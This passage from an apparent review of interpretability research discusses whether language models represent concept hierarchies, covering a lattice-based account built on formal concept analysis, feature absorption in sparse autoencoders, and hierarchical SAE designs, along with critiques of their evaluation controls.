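A tree gives each concept one parent, but an eagle is both a bird and a predator, and many predators are not birds. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, therefore describes concepts by their attributes, using a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis. It starts from a table like this one:

| | Flies | Hunts | Swims |
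| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dove | yes | | |
| eagle | yes | yes | |
| wolf | | yes | |
| pike | | yes | yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that the objects share. For example, eagle, wolf and pike form a concept with "hunts", and dove and eagle form one with "flies".

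The meet of two concepts contains the objects that belong to both, so the meet of fliers and hunters is the eagle, with the attributes "flies" and "hunts". The join is the narrowest concept that covers both. Eagle and pike share only the attribute "hunts", so their join is the concept of hunters, which also includes the wolf. A system is a lattice if every two concepts in it have a meet and a join.

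To find a lattice in a model, Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d_m ≥ τ_m

Each attribute thus cuts the space in two, and a concept is the region on the "yes" side of all its cuts. Since real attributes are rarely so clear-cut, Xiong also gives each concept C a profile π_C, which lists its average dot product with every attribute direction. The degree to which A is a kind of B is then

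Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where both sums run over all attributes. The function φ turns B's value into a positive weight, and σ turns A's value into a number between 0 and 1. The score is high when A is strong on the attributes that matter most for B.

Xiong compares two profiles attribute by attribute, taking the smaller value for the meet and the larger for the join. These rules look reversed as printed. If fliers have 0.9 for flying and 0.2 for hunting, and hunters have 0.1 for flying and 0.8 for hunting, then their meet, flying hunters, should be high on both attributes, which requires the larger values.

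### Results and missing controls

Xiong tested the idea on five parts of WordNet, with between 1,009 and 7,704 objects each, and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and decide which objects have them. The object vectors came from the model's last hidden states, averaged over an object's tokens and its synonyms, so names of several tokens were no problem. Linear discriminant analysis supplied the attribute directions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were:

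| Domain | Attributes, averages | Attributes, fitted directions | "Is a", averages | "Is a", fitted directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 63.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 63.3 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 68.1 | 80.1 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 63.9 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 68.4 | 75.0 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

The "averages" columns show a simpler baseline. A random baseline scored about 45–50 on attributes and 33–50 on "is a" relations. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B gave broadly similar results, though Mistral did worse than the baseline on "is a" relations between plants.

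Xiong also tested meets and joins on 200 pairs of concepts per domain and found that the method ranked the right answers higher than both baselines did. The published examples are less convincing. The join of dog and wolf gives sensible words such as "predator", "canine" and "mammal". But the meet of horse and zebra, which should be practically empty, gives "pony", "stallion" and "foal", all of them horses and not zebras.

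The objection to the polytopes also applies to the lattice. Xiong's proof that a lattice exists works for any fixed table of objects and attributes, as Xiong acknowledges by calling it a standard result. Even random directions with arbitrary thresholds would produce a lattice. How well the directions predict attributes and "is a" relations does need explaining, but the controls for this are limited.

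A random baseline shows what guessing would score, but not what the fitting procedure could score with meaningless attributes. Three of the five domains have fewer objects than the model's 4,096 dimensions, so only tests on unseen objects are informative there, as with the parallelograms of countries and capitals. The scores probably come from such tests, since Xiong mentions a training set and the scores are well short of perfect. If so, made-up attributes should score close to chance, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

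Shared words in the names could also raise the scores. A direction that learned to detect the token "eagle" from "golden eagle" will correctly predict that a bald eagle hunts. Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserve much of this token information, so running the same procedure on an untrained model would show how much of the score shared words explain.

What the "is a" result shows depends on which false pairs the test included. Similarity alone could distinguish "a dog is an animal" from "a dog is a jellyfish", but only reversed pairs, such as "an animal is a dog", test whether the profiles encode which concept is broader. The paper doesn't report how many of the false pairs were reversed.

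## Can a dictionary be trained to recover a concept hierarchy?

Park et al. and Xiong both started with WordNet categories and looked for matching directions. An SAE starts with no categories, so a hierarchy among its features would be better evidence that the model has one. But standard SAEs are poorly suited to finding hierarchies because their training favors using few features at a time, which makes a general feature such as "dog" less likely to be active alongside a specific one such as "corgi".

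### How "corgi" absorbs "dog"

Suppose a model represents every dog with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a corgi. The hidden state is then (1, 1) for a corgi and (1, 0) for any other dog. Two dictionaries rebuild both states perfectly:

| Dictionary | Directions | Strengths for another dog | Strengths for a corgi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | dog (1, 0), corgi (0, 1) | dog 1 | dog 1, corgi 1 |
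| Absorbed | dog (1, 0), corgi (0.71, 0.71) | dog 1 | corgi 1.41 |

For a corgi, the strengths add up to 2 in the separate dictionary and 1.41 in the absorbed one, so a penalty on the total favours the absorbed one. A limit on the number of active features also favours it, because it uses one feature instead of two. However, its "dog" feature no longer activates on corgis.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. A related problem, feature splitting, can leave a larger dictionary with a feature for each dog breed but none for dogs in general.

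Absorption helps an SAE only if one concept implies the other. If corgis could occur without dogs, the merged feature would add "dog" where it doesn't belong. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only with another, the SAE merged the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the other two.

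Researchers found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which has its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature is about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature is on other S tokens, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing everything in the feature except its "starts with S" part had no significant effect. So the model does use the first-letter information in "short", but a researcher who relied on the "starts with S" feature would miss it.

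Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. The test uses spelling rather than meaning, and later studies have adopted it as the standard measure of absorption.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give a similar example that involves word meaning more directly. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary with 300 features had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", because a separate feature had absorbed the name.

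Splitting does not prove a hierarchy, however, because an SAE may only be dividing up a curve, such as the circle of weekdays. Even in artificial data with no broader and narrower concepts, Bhalla and colleagues saw SAEs spread single shapes over many features unless the number of active features was about right.

### Nested dictionaries and features chosen in sequence

The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes absorption expensive. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to rebuild the hidden state on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

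loss = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + …

Here ĥ₁ uses only the smallest group, ĥ₂ uses the next smallest, and so on. If the smallest group in the example contains only "dog", its squared error for a corgi is 1 when "dog" is active and 2 when it isn't, so absorption now increases the error. However, a general feature that has to reconstruct the input alone has the lowest error if it leans slightly towards the most common breeds, which can make its direction represent the general concept less precisely.

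On artificial data with a known tree of features, a standard SAE absorbed the general features into more specific ones, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption and made concepts easier to detect or remove using a few features, but its reconstruction was slightly less accurate. It only ranks features from general to specific, so researchers still have to work out which ones belong together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

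*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how an SAE selects features. Its matching-pursuit SAE picks the feature that best matches the hidden state, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then picks the feature that best matches what remains. If a corgi's hidden state is (1, 0.8), the SAE first picks "dog" and is left with (0, 0.8), which matches "corgi". The remainder is always at right angles to the feature just chosen, so the next feature adds something that one did not capture.

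The method doesn't always pick the general feature first, though. If the dictionary contains the absorbed corgi feature, (0.71, 0.71), that feature matches best, with a dot product of 1.27 against 1 for "dog". Subtracting it leaves almost nothing for "dog" to explain. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small and found that the matching-pursuit SAE rebuilt hidden states best but had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. The extra absorption may come from picking absorbed features first, as in this example.

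### A small dictionary for each general feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Kiho Park is one of the co-authors, and the design follows the geometry of his earlier paper, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a step within a small space of breeds. Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) rebuilds a hidden state in four steps:

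1. A TopK SAE picks the 32 strongest general features, such as "dog".
2. For each of these, a learned matrix compresses the hidden state to four or eight numbers.
3. A small SAE that belongs to that general feature picks the strongest of its own 16 or 64 features, such as "corgi".
4. Another matrix expands the result to full length, and the H-SAE adds it to the general feature.

In symbols, with the sum running over the active general features,

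ĥ = Σ (z_j d_j + B_j SAE_j(A_j h))

where d_j is the direction of general feature j, z_j is its strength, and A_j and B_j are the two matrices. "Corgi" can be active only if "dog" is. The loss also includes the error of the general features alone, at a tenth of the weight, so that they do more than switch the small SAEs on. But the general features still form a flat dictionary, which may contain its own "corgi" and absorb "dog" in the old way.

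Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed hidden states much better than flat TopK SAEs with the same number of general features, with little extra computation. Part of the gain must come from greater capacity, since the H-SAEs use a specific feature alongside each of their 32 active general features, while the flat SAEs had only 32 active features.

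Absorption was lower in the H-SAEs than in the flat SAEs and grew more slowly with dictionary size. The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French and compared the eight strongest features at the last token. On average, a passage and its translation shared 3.8 of the eight features when using the H-SAE and 3.1 when using the flat SAE. This is a moderate improvement, but most features still differed between the two languages.

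The evidence for a hierarchy is a collection of examples. A feature for marriage has more specific features for engagement and divorce, one for airports has US airports and airport size, and one for the San Francisco Bay Area has Stanford. These groupings are sensible, but divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. The small dictionaries seem to learn what tends to come up within a topic, which is a looser relation than WordNet's "is a kind of".

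*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts the design to image classifiers that predict human-labelled concepts as an intermediate step. Starting from coarse labels, the adapted version finds narrower concepts, such as "apple", and still narrower ones, such as "red apple". Several specific features can be active under each general one, and researchers could in principle add further levels in the same way.

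### A tree with movable branches

In an H-SAE, every general feature has the same number of children. Cao and colleagues let the number vary and allow more than two levels. They also use a stricter definition of parent and child. Researchers usually call one feature the parent of another if the first is active nearly every time the second is, but this produces false pairs. One feature in GPT-2 small was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it counted as the parent of many others. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "weekdays", and counted as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those words.

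Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child is active, take its direction c, and compute

score = min(c · d_child, c · d_parent)

where the two d's are the features' directions. The score is high only if both features help to rebuild the child's concept. For corgis, c is (0.71, 0.71), so the separate "dog" and "corgi" features score 0.71, and a meaningless feature at right angles to both would score 0 as a parent. The absorbed pair also scores 0.71, but it fails the activation condition, because "dog" is inactive on corgis. The researchers give another example of why both conditions are necessary. A feature for tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the direction for "Monday" better than the time feature did, although it represents number prefixes.

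A Tree SAE divides its features into two or four layers and assigns each feature a parent, which is either a feature in an earlier layer or a root that is always active. A feature keeps its strength only if its parent is active, which enforces the activation condition. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the errors after each layer, and this encourages the parent to contribute to the child's concept. Every few thousand steps, training also moves children that have stopped activating to parents with large total errors.

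The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and dictionaries with about 24,600 features. Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and rebuilt hidden states better than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. To test the hierarchy, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and counted a parent-child pair as valid if both features' directions were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than the other designs, although some of their pairs failed.

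A high score on this test may show that training shaped the pairs as intended, rather than found pairs already in GPT-2. The researchers designed the loss to produce pairs that pass the test, and they prove in a simplified setting that the loss pulls the parent's direction towards the child's concept. The procedure also chooses new parents by their errors, not their meaning.

### What makes a hierarchy meaningful?

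Most of these papers define success in their own way. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose seven requirements and a measure for each, using images. With "tennis" as the parent and "tennis racket" as a child, they are:

| Requirement | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Each feature has a recognisable meaning | How similar the images that activate it are |
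| "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" | How often the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| The children of "tennis" are related | How similar their typical images are |
| "Tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| "Tennis" is at least as strong as "tennis racket" | Share of images with both active where this is true |
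| "Tennis" usually comes with one of its children | Share of the parent's images with an active child |
| "Tennis" gets stronger as its children do | Rank correlation with the strongest child |

They compared six designs with about 6,100 features each: a TopK SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE, the H-SAE, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, and EWG-SAE, which penalises different groups of features at different rates. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries of different sizes, as Bussmann and colleagues do, and the other nests different numbers of active features. They did not test the Tree SAE. They trained the dictionaries on representations of images, not text, from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the language model Gemma-4, which also accepts images.

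The H-SAE comes with its own hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked two features if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, then removed isolated groups, parents with too many children, and redundant links. The results for CLIP were:

| Dictionary | Features in the hierarchy | In the third level or deeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
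| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

The flat TopK SAE did surprisingly well. A third of its features fit into a hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. Its feature strengths were less consistent, because a strong child often came with a weak parent, a pattern Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. In every design, parent and child strengths were positively correlated on average but negatively correlated in many groups. Some of these negative correlations may be harmless because, as the researchers point out, an image can show an egg clearly without making it clear that a chicken laid it.

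The Matryoshka SAE with nested numbers of active features had the most consistent strengths and the only deep hierarchy. In one branch, birds include chickens, which divide into roosters, hens and eggs. But about 1,700 of its features overlapped with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one, so much of the depth may come from near-duplicates. Its "pool" feature covers swimming pools and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions.

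The H-SAE met the activation requirements mostly by design, but its child features had little recognisable meaning. For example, one parent feature was fairly coherent, covering environmental scenes and pollution, but the images that most strongly activated one of its children had nothing obvious in common. This result may not carry over to language, because this H-SAE had only 361 general features, while the largest one in Muchane and colleagues' work had about 16,000. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy because its similar features were rarely active together.

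Results for the other two image models were broadly similar, which suggests that the problems come from the SAEs rather than the representations. The researchers also report that hierarchies from different training runs had similar numbers of features and links, but this doesn't show that they contained the same features.

The measure of specificity is flawed because it rates any feature with varied images as general, even a meaningless one. Together with the 90% rule, this could produce the same kind of false parent that Cao and colleagues found. Removing parents with too many children helps, and the high similarity between siblings in the TopK SAE suggests that most of its groups are real. The measure ordered 94% of links correctly in ImageNet's human-made hierarchy of image classes, but that hierarchy contains no meaningless classes.

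### Discovered or imposed?

An SAE with a built-in tree returns a tree even when the data have no hierarchy. For example, a model might represent coloured shapes, with every colour equally likely to go with every shape. An H-SAE could still make "red" a general feature with "triangle" and "square" under it, and repeat both shapes under "blue". Every branch would look sensible to a person reading the examples.

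If the hierarchy is real, giving the children random parents should lower its scores. Grandien and colleagues ran a similar check and found that siblings in the H-SAE were hardly more similar than randomly chosen features, so its tree seems mostly imposed, at least for images. For the Tree SAE, the closest experiment is a training run in which children kept their original parents. Cao and colleagues report how many features stayed inactive in that run, but not how many pairs passed their hierarchy test. If nearly as many passed as in the standard run, we could learn little about GPT-2 from the test.

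A network with random weights would be another useful control. Muchane and colleagues found "What", "Where" and "Who" grouped under a feature for question words, and a group like this might appear in a random network too.

Comparing the learned hierarchy with a taxonomy not used in training would give stronger evidence. Bussmann and colleagues and Costa and colleagues did this with artificial trees. Hill and colleagues did it with computer-generated kitchen images, using labels for ingredients and their varieties that were withheld from the model. The average score was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they counted only concepts that matched a withheld label with a score above 0.7, so the averages were bound to be fairly high and don't show how many discovered concepts matched no label. Nobody seems to have compared a tree learned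 from a language model's hidden states with WordNet in this way.

Even a perfect match with WordNet wouldn't show that the model uses the tree. Researchers would have to change a parent feature and measure the effect on several children. If the model uses the tree, removing "dog" should make it worse at answering whether corgis and greyhounds bark. Removing "corgi" should affect questions about corgis' short legs, but not questions about barking or greyhounds. Hill and colleagues intervened on discovered concepts, and correcting them often improved the answers, but their classifiers are designed to compute answers from those concepts. The closest experiment in language models is Chanin and colleagues' work with "short", but it tested a feature that had absorbed its parent, not a parent with several children.
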